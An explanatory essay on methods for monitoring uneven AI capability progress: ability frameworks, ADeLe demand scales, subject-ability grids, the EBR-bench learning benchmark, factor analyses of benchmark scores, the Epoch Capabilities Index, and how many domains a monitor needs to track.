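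The ability to find software flaws is harder to assign to a domain. In DeepMind's framework, understanding code is part of perception, writing it is part of generation, knowing about it is part of memory, and solving algorithmic problems is part of problem solving. A large improvement in finding flaws would therefore raise four scores a little, and each of those scores also covers many unrelated abilities. On the OECD's problem-solving scale, a language model that became excellent at finding flaws in ordinary code might not change AI's rating. Symbolic programs were already superhuman at model checking, an automatic way of verifying that a system meets its specification, and the OECD counted this towards AI's level 2 rating. The laboratories' safety frameworks, which start from possible harms, explicitly include cyber capabilities.

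Repairing a machine involves working out what is wrong and then physically fixing it. AI could get much better at the first part without any progress in robotics. An AI that talks a less-skilled technician through a repair is one of the advances that Epoch AI thinks could bring a surge in use. The OECD's manipulation scale wouldn't register this advance, because the technician does the manipulating. O*NET lists troubleshooting and repairing as separate skills, so a monitor using it could track one without the other.

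O*NET does best on all three cases, though only as a list of names. It has no tests of AI, and almost 19,000 tasks is far too many to measure. But a frame can be much longer than the list of domains that a monitor actually tests, and adding a line to it costs almost nothing. Survey statisticians sometimes combine overlapping frames, as when a telephone survey draws on both landline and mobile numbers and adjusts for people who have both. A monitor could do something similar by using an ability list for its broad groups, going through O*NET's skills to find what is missing, and giving each addition a single home. (Another solution is to stop forcing each task into one domain, either with a grid that crosses abilities with subjects or with scales like ADeLe's, which rate how much of each ability a task demands.)

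### Abilities that people don't have

All these lists are based on human abilities, so they may leave out abilities that only AI has. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this and mention two that AI already has, sensing with LiDAR (laser range-finding) and generating images directly. They consider it certain that AI will develop more capabilities that don't fit their list neatly. Their framework does have a separate entry for text perception, because language models receive text directly as data, while people take it in only through another sense, such as sight or touch. A list based on human abilities can evidently be extended, but only after someone notices what is missing.

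These lists also assume that abilities fit together in AI as they do in people. Factor analysis works from differences between people's scores, so an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree doesn't show up in the results. Test-makers can also safely assume that someone who does calculus can count. Fang and colleagues describe "ability inversion" in language models, where a model may do well on advanced reasoning but be unreliable at counting or following simple rules. A model could therefore score high in mathematics while lacking a basic skill that the test left out.

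The OECD defends using categories of human ability on the grounds that human abilities hardly change, so its framework will stay informative as AI benchmarks are replaced. People outside the field can also understand these categories. This is a strong argument for anyone comparing AI with workers or students, because that comparison requires human categories.

Dividing AI capability by human abilities, as the OECD does, is weaker for early warning. A category can stay the same long after it stops being informative, and mathematics stopped being informative when GPT-5 got full marks. The OECD expects its framework to stay informative only until AI surpasses the full range of human performance, and AI will pass people in some domains long before others. The OECD has considered extending its scales to abilities that differ in kind from human ones, not just human abilities performed faster or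 more accurately.

In the meantime, a monitor can keep the human categories and add one for everything that doesn't fit. Survey researchers do this when they offer "other, please specify" as an answer, then create a new category if enough people write in the same thing. It is important to read what ends up there. Fang and colleagues discarded 196 subskill labels from their analysis because they didn't match the final scheme. Many may have been labelling mistakes, and discarding them made sense for a study of existing categories, but a monitor looking for unlisted abilities should read such labels first.

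## Capabilities that cut across subject matter

Tracking cross-cutting capabilities, which are useful in many subjects, can give a monitor some warning of progress in domains that aren't on its list. Chemistry, law and machine repair are very different subjects, but all three involve planning, using tools, remembering earlier steps and learning from mistakes. If AI gets much better at one of these capabilities, it may improve in dozens of subjects at once, including some that nobody thought to list.

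This is a good reason to track abilities as well as subjects, but not instead of them, because performance in one subject can also improve on its own. A laboratory might train a model on a large archive of contracts, or connect it to new chemistry software, and a general test of planning would not show the resulting improvement.

Many jobs seem to depend on the same abilities. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much each of 18 abilities mattered in their work, and the answers converged on a shared core of abilities. Existing benchmarks also cover abilities better than subjects. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) sorted 72,342 benchmark tasks for AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by taking actions) by the work they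 resemble. The tasks covered 85.4% of skills but only 56.5% of work domains, with most of the effort in mathematics and engineering. For the other domains, these benchmarks may be able to warn of growing AI capabilities only by showing progress in shared abilities.

### How ADeLe predicts success on new tasks

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) uses scores on shared abilities to forecast performance on particular tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built it from 16,108 questions in 20 existing benchmarks (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). Eleven of its 18 dimensions are mental abilities, such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are fields of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two are how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it.

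In the method's first step, GPT-4o rated how much of each dimension a question demands, from 0 to 5 or above, using written descriptions and examples of each level. A puzzle about a character's mistaken belief might demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

Zhou and colleagues then estimate a model's level on each dimension by plotting how often it succeeds at each level of demand. They leave out questions that demand more of some other dimension. Otherwise, a model might get a low chemistry score because it got the arithmetic wrong. They fit a curve to the results, and the model's level is the demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, the same convention as in METR's time horizon. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had a level of 4.3 in natural science.

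Comparing a model's ability levels with a task's demands gives a forecast. For example, a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second level is too low. Zhou and colleagues made their actual predictions by training a separate statistical model for each AI model, using the demand ratings, the AI model's past results and a measure of how hard each answer was to guess.

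The predictions were scored by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The averages below cover 15 models and give more weight to the more accurate ones.

| What was new to the predictor | ADeLe, average | ADeLe, OpenAI's o1 only | Language model trained to predict success, average |
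|---|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

ADeLe has no advantage on familiar tasks but does better on unfamiliar ones, which matter more to anyone worried about unlisted domains. Even so, a score of 0.75 still allows many errors. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models such as o1, which write out intermediate steps before answering and were the strongest models in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that the benchmarks covered.

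Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports a more favorable figure, about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The closest results in the 2025 paper are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks, which fell to 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks. AUROC also doesn't measure the percentage of forecasts that were right.

The estimated levels also show a gain that cuts across subjects. Levels in the knowledge dimensions depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models had higher levels in logic and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also in identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is based on only about 300 questions. If it is right, monitoring only mathematics and coding would have missed a social side effect of training models to reason.

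For an unlisted subject, a monitor could collect a few dozen typical tasks, rate their demands and see which ability is holding AI back. If decisions on planning applications mostly demand level 4 in attention and the best model is at 3.5, a rise in the best model's attention level is a reason to test AI on those decisions directly. Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in the supplement to the *Nature* version that ability levels can predict success even on untested combinations of demands. Their own figures for new benchmarks suggest that such forecasts can help decide what to test next but can't replace testing.

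ADeLe's first version also covers only text, and few of its questions involve acting over many steps. Extending it to agents will take more than adding questions. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found that the state of the existing code and the tests a solution must pass help predict how hard a coding task is for an agent, beyond what the task's wording conveys. A rater who reads only the instructions will therefore miss part of the demand.

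### Grids of subjects and abilities

A simpler way to track both is a grid, with subjects as rows and abilities as columns. Each test belongs in a cell, such as "reasoning in medicine". *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this design to evaluate 304 models in Chinese. Its grid has six rows (science and mathematics, healthcare, finance, law and policy, general language, and agents and tools) and four columns (knowledge retrieval, logical reasoning, following instructions, and open-ended writing).

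The grid helps locate a model's weakness. A model that does badly throughout the healthcare row probably lacks medical knowledge, while one that does badly throughout the reasoning column has a more general problem. The distinction mattered in ReLE, where models' scores in professional subjects correlated at only 0.26 with their scores in general language and reasoning.

Fang, Li and colleagues call the grid inherently sparse, yet 23 of its 24 cells contain questions. The exception is open-ended writing for agents and tools. They could fill the rest because the categories are broad and short questions can test most of them. The cells are still very uneven, with 21,450 questions on reasoning in science and mathematics but 887 on open-ended writing in law. (The cells add up to 175,971 questions, although the paper gives a total of 207,843.)

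The more finely a benchmark is divided by subject and capability, the fewer tasks each cell contains. *SkillsBench* (2026) sorts 87 agent tasks by eight domains and five capabilities, an average of about two tasks per cell. Two of its domains have fewer than eight tasks each, and the paper warns against drawing conclusions about them. A grid of 20 subjects by ADeLe's 18 dimensions would have 360 cells. At 50 questions per cell, it would need 18,000 questions, more than ADeLe's whole collection. Some combinations of subject and dimension would also make little sense.

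Cost is the other reason for empty cells. Fang, Li and colleagues estimate that running one model through their full set would cost about $230. They saved 70% of this by first trying 5% of the questions in each category, then spending more where a model's results varied most and questions were cheap. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.96 with those from the full set. But ReLE has no columns for memory, long autonomous work or learning from experience, which take far longer to test. A grid will tend to have empty cells where tests are expensive, however important those cells are.

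### Covering a grid with ten tests

Suppose a monitor wants to follow six subjects and five abilities but can run only 10 tests for the 30 subject-ability pairs. The scores below are hypothetical.

| | Planning | Memory | Learning from experience | Long autonomous work | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 40 | | | | |
| Law | 50 | 55 | | | |
| Medicine | | 60 | 30 | | |
| Coding | | | 45 | 70 | |
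| Finance | | | | 50 | 65 |
| Machine repair | | | | | 35 |

Every subject has at least one test and every ability has two. If AI's memory improves across subjects, the memory scores in law and medicine should both rise while the other scores stay the same. If a laboratory trains a model on new medical data, both medicine scores should rise. A rise in the law planning score alone would suggest a change specific to that combination, or a fault in the test. Chemistry has only one test, so if its score rises alone, the monitor can't tell whether AI has improved at chemistry in general or only at planning in chemistry.

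The monitor can also estimate the empty cells if it assumes that each score is the sum of a subject effect and an ability effect. In law, AI scores 5 points higher on memory than on planning. It scores 40 on planning in chemistry, so its memory score there should be about 45. Six tests could cover every row and column, but estimating every cell takes at least ten (6 + 5 − 1).

Some of these estimates are poor. The one for memory in chemistry combines three test scores, but the one for tool use in chemistry combines nine. If each score has an independent typical error of 5 points, the estimates have typical errors of about 9 and 15 points. Testing all five abilities in coding, and planning in all six subjects, would also take ten tests, and every estimate would then need only three scores. But the monitor would measure memory only in coding, so a rise there wouldn't show whether memory had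 improved in other subjects.

Estimating the cells uses all ten scores, so neither layout leaves any to check whether the effects of subject and ability add together. AI could improve from 10 to 80 at long autonomous work in chemistry without changing any score in the table. A monitor worried about a particular combination has to test it directly.

### EBR-bench, a test of learning from experience

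The ability to learn from experience cuts across subjects and could make monitoring of other capabilities less reliable. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that an AI system able to learn on the job could acquire dangerous capabilities after its developer has finished safety testing and released it.

In EBR-bench, AI systems repeatedly play a board game called Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it, and because it requires long-term strategy but little spatial reasoning. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and has 21 possible objectives. The models get the rules and can keep notes, and only their last few playthroughs count towards the score.

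In July 2026, scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below an expert human's score of 20 objectives. Newer models did better than older ones only because they started from higher scores. They also explored little, often building similar decks of cards. Even a guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

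The results changed within months. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI considered the tactic legitimate, but it banned the card because the benchmark was supposed to measure broader learning. With the card banned, the best models still average above the median human.

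A high score alone doesn't show learning, since a model may be good at the game from the start. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the difference was zero or negative for the models tested by the end of July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

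This benchmark uses only one game, and the models learn mainly by writing notes for themselves. An outside audit concluded that the set-up probably holds models back, and Epoch AI agrees that it likely doesn't measure the upper limit of their learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides some support from a different test, of how many actions a system needs in an unfamiliar environment. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. A monitor that tested learning once, in July, and planned to retest a year later would already have an outdated picture.

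### Agency as a domain or a multiplier

Agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without detailed instructions, is hard to place on a list of domains. ReLE treats it as a subject alongside law and finance, which is partly justified because developers can train for it separately. Specialised agent systems scored 74.8 in ReLE's agent and tool category, against 62.4 for commercial models, although the two groups' overall scores were almost the same. But Fang, Li and colleagues attribute most of the gap to training on the test's exact format, so the higher score may be weak evidence of how well these systems would pursue a goal elsewhere.

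The case for treating agency as a multiplier is that an agent always works on a task in some subject. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An AI that carries out each step correctly 90% of the time finishes about 12% of projects, but at 99% it finishes about 82%. Suppose also that the AI has the knowledge it needs for 90% of chemistry projects and 20% of nursing projects. Its overall success rate in each field is the chance that it has the knowledge multiplied by the chance that it carries out every step correctly.

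| | Success at 90% per step | Success at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 11% | 74% |
| Nursing | 2% | 16% |

The improvement in agency multiplies success by almost seven in both subjects, but it adds 63 percentage points in chemistry and only 14 in nursing. Scores on a chemistry quiz would not change. The ten-test grid could mislead, because adding the nursing gain to chemistry's old score would give 25% instead of 74%. Using ratios, or equivalently logarithms of the success rates, would solve this problem if the multiplier were the same everywhere.

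Agency probably doesn't advance evenly across subjects. METR's 2025 comparison put computer use about two years behind software, and OpenAI's agents did well on some parts of AI research and badly on others. It therefore makes more sense to treat agency as an ability and test it in several very different subjects. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, AI works alone for weeks to rebuild real programs, and the best score by early July 2026 was 56%. The benchmark is a demanding test of long autonomous work, but it covers only coding. A monitor would learn more about agency from a second test in chemistry or finance than from another one in coding.

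Agency scores also depend on the software around the model. In EBR-bench, Epoch AI changed how much text a model could accumulate before condensing it into a summary. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. A monitor that changes such settings between rounds could mistake the effect for a jump in ability, so it should rerun an older model under the new settings before comparing results.

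## How many independent dimensions benchmark results contain

If AI models' scores in mathematics, coding and law always rose and fell together, a monitor could test one subject and infer the scores in the other two. How well this works depends on how many independent dimensions benchmark results contain, meaning how many separate numbers it takes to describe a model's scores. Researchers have found that a single number describes language models' scores surprisingly well, but they disagree about how much it misses and why it works.

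### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually convert each column to z-scores, here measured against the average model rather than the average person. Factor analysis then looks for a hidden quantity, a factor, that would explain why the columns rise and fall together. With one factor, each score in the table breaks down like this:

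score = loading × factor + residual

Each model has a factor value, and each benchmark has a loading, which is how strongly scores on it depend on the factor. Suppose a model's factor value is 1.5 and a law benchmark's loading is 0.8. The model's predicted law score is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 standard deviations above the average model. If it scores 1.9, its residual is 0.7, the part of the result that the factor doesn't predict. A factor that accounts for much of the variation across benchmarks is a general factor.

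Squaring a benchmark's loading on a factor gives the share of the benchmark's variance (the standard deviation squared) that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.8 means 64%. Averaging the squares over all the benchmarks gives the factor's share of the total variance. Even with a loading of 0.9, where the factor explains 81% of the variance, scores typically differ from the factor's prediction by 0.44 standard deviations.

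Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis, but it does not set aside variance that belongs to one benchmark alone. It finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, then the best weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component's eigenvalue is the variance it captures, in units of one benchmark's variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The largest component had an eigenvalue of 9.53 out of a total of 12, or 79% of the variance.

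Even a table of random numbers has some components that are larger than others, so researchers use parallel analysis to identify components larger than chance would produce. They generate many random tables of the same shape, run the same analysis on each, and keep a component only if its eigenvalue is above the 95th percentile of the eigenvalues at the same rank in the random tables. In Zhu's data, the largest eigenvalue was far above its threshold of 1.79. The next was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept one dimension.

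This method can only detect dimensions that several benchmarks share. Suppose one of 12 benchmarks measured persuasion, and its scores were uncorrelated with those of the other 11. It would form its own component with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. With a threshold like Zhu's, parallel analysis would discard that component as noise, even though it reflected an independent ability. Two persuasion benchmarks would form a component with an eigenvalue of 1 plus their correlation, so it would count only if their correlation exceeded 0.57. AI may therefore have more than one ability even when the analysis finds one dimension, because that finding means only that the benchmarks in the table give no solid evidence of another ability that several of them share.

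### What the studies found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The factors were moderately correlated, so a model that was good at one tended to be good at the others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) also described three dimensions, but these were general capability, reasoning and programming.

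Other researchers found one dominant dimension and little or nothing else. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reported a strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor in ten standard benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a single component in five benchmarks.

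Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a borderline second one. Models that scored high on the second component tended to be good at agent tasks but bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance | Dimensions reported |
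|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together | Three |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% for the largest, about 97% for three | Three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor | One general, one narrower |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half for the largest | One, plus a borderline second |
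| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | One |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | One |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% for the largest | One |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some come from factor analysis and others from principal components. But nearly all are higher than the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac say general factors usually explain in tests of people.

### Why the counts differ

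Studies disagree partly because they use different rules to count dimensions. The 2023 study used the Hull method, which balances a solution's fit against its simplicity. Ruan and colleagues counted the components needed to capture nearly all the variance. Parallel analysis, which is usually stricter, gave one dimension in four of the studies in the table. Zhu cites work by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors in 44 benchmarks under a looser rule.

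The number of dimensions found in a single dataset can depend on the method used. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that two criteria gave three dimensions for the same eight safety benchmarks, while another version of parallel analysis gave two. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but as many as three components passed parallel analysis. Ilić and Gignac found one dimension using parallel analysis, but a one-factor model fitted their data poorly. They note that parallel analysis gives the wrong number in about a quarter of cases.

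The choice of tests matters at least as much. The 2023 study included four tests of next-word prediction, which the other studies in the table did not use. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at next-word prediction (−0.50). Tests that respond to the same training in opposite ways are likely to end up on separate factors. By contrast, nine of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's data were made from sections of a single benchmark, MMLU, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity of their tests may have made the general factor look stronger than it is.

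The choice of benchmarks can greatly affect how strongly results correlate. The average correlation among all eight safety benchmarks was only 0.10, compared with 0.79 among Zhu's 12 benchmarks. A single dimension seems to summarize results best for tests of whether a model can get the right answer, and may do so much less well for tests of how a model behaves.

The sample of models also affects the count. Burnell and colleagues' three-factor solution from 2023 fitted poorly, as they expected with only 29 models and 27 tasks. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, whereas Zhu kept only models with complete results.

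Dimensions too weak to pass parallel analysis may still help predict scores. Zhu tested this on four benchmarks of professional or agentic work by hiding each one in turn and predicting its scores from the other 11. A model's average score explained 77% of the variance in the hidden benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall. With either the average or the three factors, about a fifth of the variance remained unexplained, even though three of the 11 other benchmarks were of the same broad type as the hidden one.

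### Correlations within and across categories

A simpler way to see how closely domains are connected is to compare how benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Epoch AI looked at 15 benchmarks in four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and other). The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

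The small difference between these correlations makes it easier to estimate general progress from a few domains, but it also makes residuals harder to interpret. Squaring the correlations shows that one benchmark's ranking explains about 62% of the variation in another's within a category and 46% across categories. Two coding benchmarks therefore disagree almost as much as a coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark do. If a model does unexpectedly well on one coding benchmark, the cause may be specific to that benchmark, so a monitor should look for the same result on a second one before concluding that the model is unusually good at coding.

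### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension from the start. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (α) determines how quickly scores climb from near 0% to near 100% as capability rises. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

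Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Even if a model from 2023 and one from 2025 share no benchmarks, they can be compared through other models that were scored on both sets. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and it rates only models with at least four benchmark scores.

Ho and colleagues concede that AI capabilities can't really be reduced to one number, but predictions based on one number are fairly good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, these predictions explained 81% of the variance on average. The residuals showed some specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

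Ho and colleagues also tested how well the method detects a general speed-up. In simulations with moderate noise where the pace doubled for all models, it detected the change within two to three months. But it raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so they recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

Epoch AI publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics version keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general one does as well in mathematics as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Its mathematics residual is therefore five points on the index's scale.

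These versions can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in general. If mathematical ability grew twice as fast as general capability, the mathematics benchmarks would get steeper slopes in the general index, because their scores would climb quickly as general capability rose. Re-estimating capability with those slopes would then give the general pace. A monitor can still use the domain versions to spot a one-off jump, or a developer whose models move from below expectation to above it.

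Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used the domain versions to compare Claude models in May. In most generations, including recent ones, Claude models scored higher in software engineering than expected from their general index. They scored lower than expected in mathematics, but that gap may be narrowing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. The later Fable 5.1 scores three points higher in software engineering than on the general index. These differences are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

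The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 of them for the cybersecurity version and recalculated everything together. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which used about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, concluded that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. Someone following only the general index would have had very little information about this domain.

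### One underlying ability or many separate efforts

A general factor shows that scores rise together, but not why. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, which it calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves the model at everything. In the contingent world, AI has many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers have enough money to work on all of them at once.

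In the two worlds, AI would progress very differently in a domain that nobody measures, such as mediating disputes between neighbours. In the deep world, AI should get better at mediation with each generation of models, even if no developer has thought about it, and a monitor could use the general index as a rough guide. In the contingent world, AI might make no progress in mediation for years and then improve suddenly as soon as a developer buys suitable training data. A monitor could not foresee that jump from the index and would learn more from watching what training data developers are collecting.

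Developers work hard on what benchmarks measure. If that is partly why scores in different domains rise together, the correlations between those scores would be a poor guide to domains that have no benchmark. For example, developers have no mediation score to advertise, so AI models' skill at mediation could improve much more slowly or erratically than the correlations between existing benchmarks suggest.

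AI's history includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The effects of instruction tuning in the 2023 study are also hard to explain if training can only raise or lower a single ability.

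The best evidence for the deep view is that scores in one area can predict scores in another. Ruan and colleagues used simple benchmarks to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, with a formula based only on models weaker than GPT-3.5. But they learned how the two kinds of score were related from those weaker models' agent scores, and a monitor has no such scores for an unmeasured domain.

Krakauer argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. After Krakauer removed it from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative. Simple arithmetic explains much of this result. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general factor, so each model's residuals must sum to roughly zero, which makes their average correlation negative. If all five vary equally, that average has to be −0.25, and Krakauer found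 −0.24. The positive correlations are more informative. Residuals on competition mathematics correlated positively with those on graduate-level science questions (0.59), as did residuals on school arithmetic with those on short coding problems (0.53).

Krakauer also found that the general factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. This could mean that developers had started to specialise, as Krakauer believes, but each group had only seven models.

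Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people for over a century. Charles Spearman thought that a kind of mental energy contributed to performance on every mental test. Godfrey Thomson replied that scores would correlate anyway if each test drew on a large sample of many small abilities, because the samples would overlap. Thomson's idea suggests a middle position for AI, in which progress spreads to an unmeasured domain to the extent that the domain needs the same abilities as those developers work on. For example, a model might get better at mediation as its reading and reasoning improve, without getting better at calming an angry person.

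Epoch AI proposes testing whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models weren't trained on follow the general factor. It is hard to tell which benchmarks are unusual, because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly may also attract too much attention.

Two existing tests come close to this proposal, but their results support different conclusions. Newer models started from higher scores in EBR-bench's obscure board game, as the deep view predicts. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes. The scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a good reason to test an unfamiliar domain directly.

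### Correlated scores and uneven growth

Most of these studies compare models with one another, while a monitor of jagged progress wants to compare speeds. Two domains can have highly correlated scores even if they never speed up at the same time, as in this hypothetical example:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in domain A | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
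| Best score in domain B | 0 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 40 |

The scores in domains A and B have a correlation of 0.94, but their yearly gains have a correlation of −1. A gains 5, 15, 5 and 15 points while B gains 15, 5, 15 and 5, so each domain speeds up when the other slows down. Even a perfect correlation between scores wouldn't mean that the domains progress at the same speed. If one domain gained 10 points every year and another gained 2, their scores would have a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores differences in scale.

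A wide range of model release dates raises the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 would score higher than GPT-2 XL on almost any benchmark. Results can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

Researchers can remove the effect of date by checking whether models that are unusually good for their release date in one domain are also unusually good in others. When Krakauer did this, the largest component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In a similar analysis by Zhu, the main factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 75% to 60%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true change could have been zero. Model size may have a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model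 evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in a large set of public leaderboard results was mostly a stand-in for size. Newer and larger models are more capable, so these adjustments also remove some real progress. Still, much of the remaining correlation must have another cause.

These findings apply only to the kinds of benchmark in the data, which mostly cover mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability. Epoch AI's index accepts only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, so it excludes those that rate models by comparing them with each other, such as WebDev Arena. These datasets contain hardly any tests of persuasion. Robotics is even harder to include, because a program that controls a robot arm usually can't answer science questions, so there are no shared scores to correlate. These studies therefore don't show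 whether progress in robotics follows the general factor.

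## How many domains to track, and the chance of missing the fastest

Tracking four to eight varied domains may be enough to estimate the average pace of AI progress, if progress is as closely correlated across domains as benchmark scores are. But a monitor has to track most of the domains on its list to have a good chance of including the fastest one.

### Estimating the average

Suppose a frame contains 20 domains. Their yearly gains all have the same standard deviation, and every pair of gains has the same correlation, r. If a monitor tracks k of these domains, their average gain has a variance of r + (1 − r)/k, taking one domain's variance as 1. The average of n independent domains would have a variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of domains, meaning how many independent ones the k domains are worth:

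n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If r is, for example, 0.68, the median correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories, then fifteen domains are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. An unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.5.

A low effective number makes the average easier to estimate, because each domain already contains much of the information in the others. Shared progress raises tracked and untracked domains equally, so it causes no error when the monitor uses some domains to estimate the average of all 20. The error comes only from the part of each gain that is specific to its domain. If the monitor picks its domains at random, the typical error, in standard deviations of one domain's gain, is:

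error = √[(1 − r) × (1/k − 1/20)]

| Domains tracked, out of 20 | Effective number | Typical error in the average | Chance that the fastest is untracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 95% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.15 | 60% |
| 15 | 1.4 | 0.07 | 25% |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0 | 0% |

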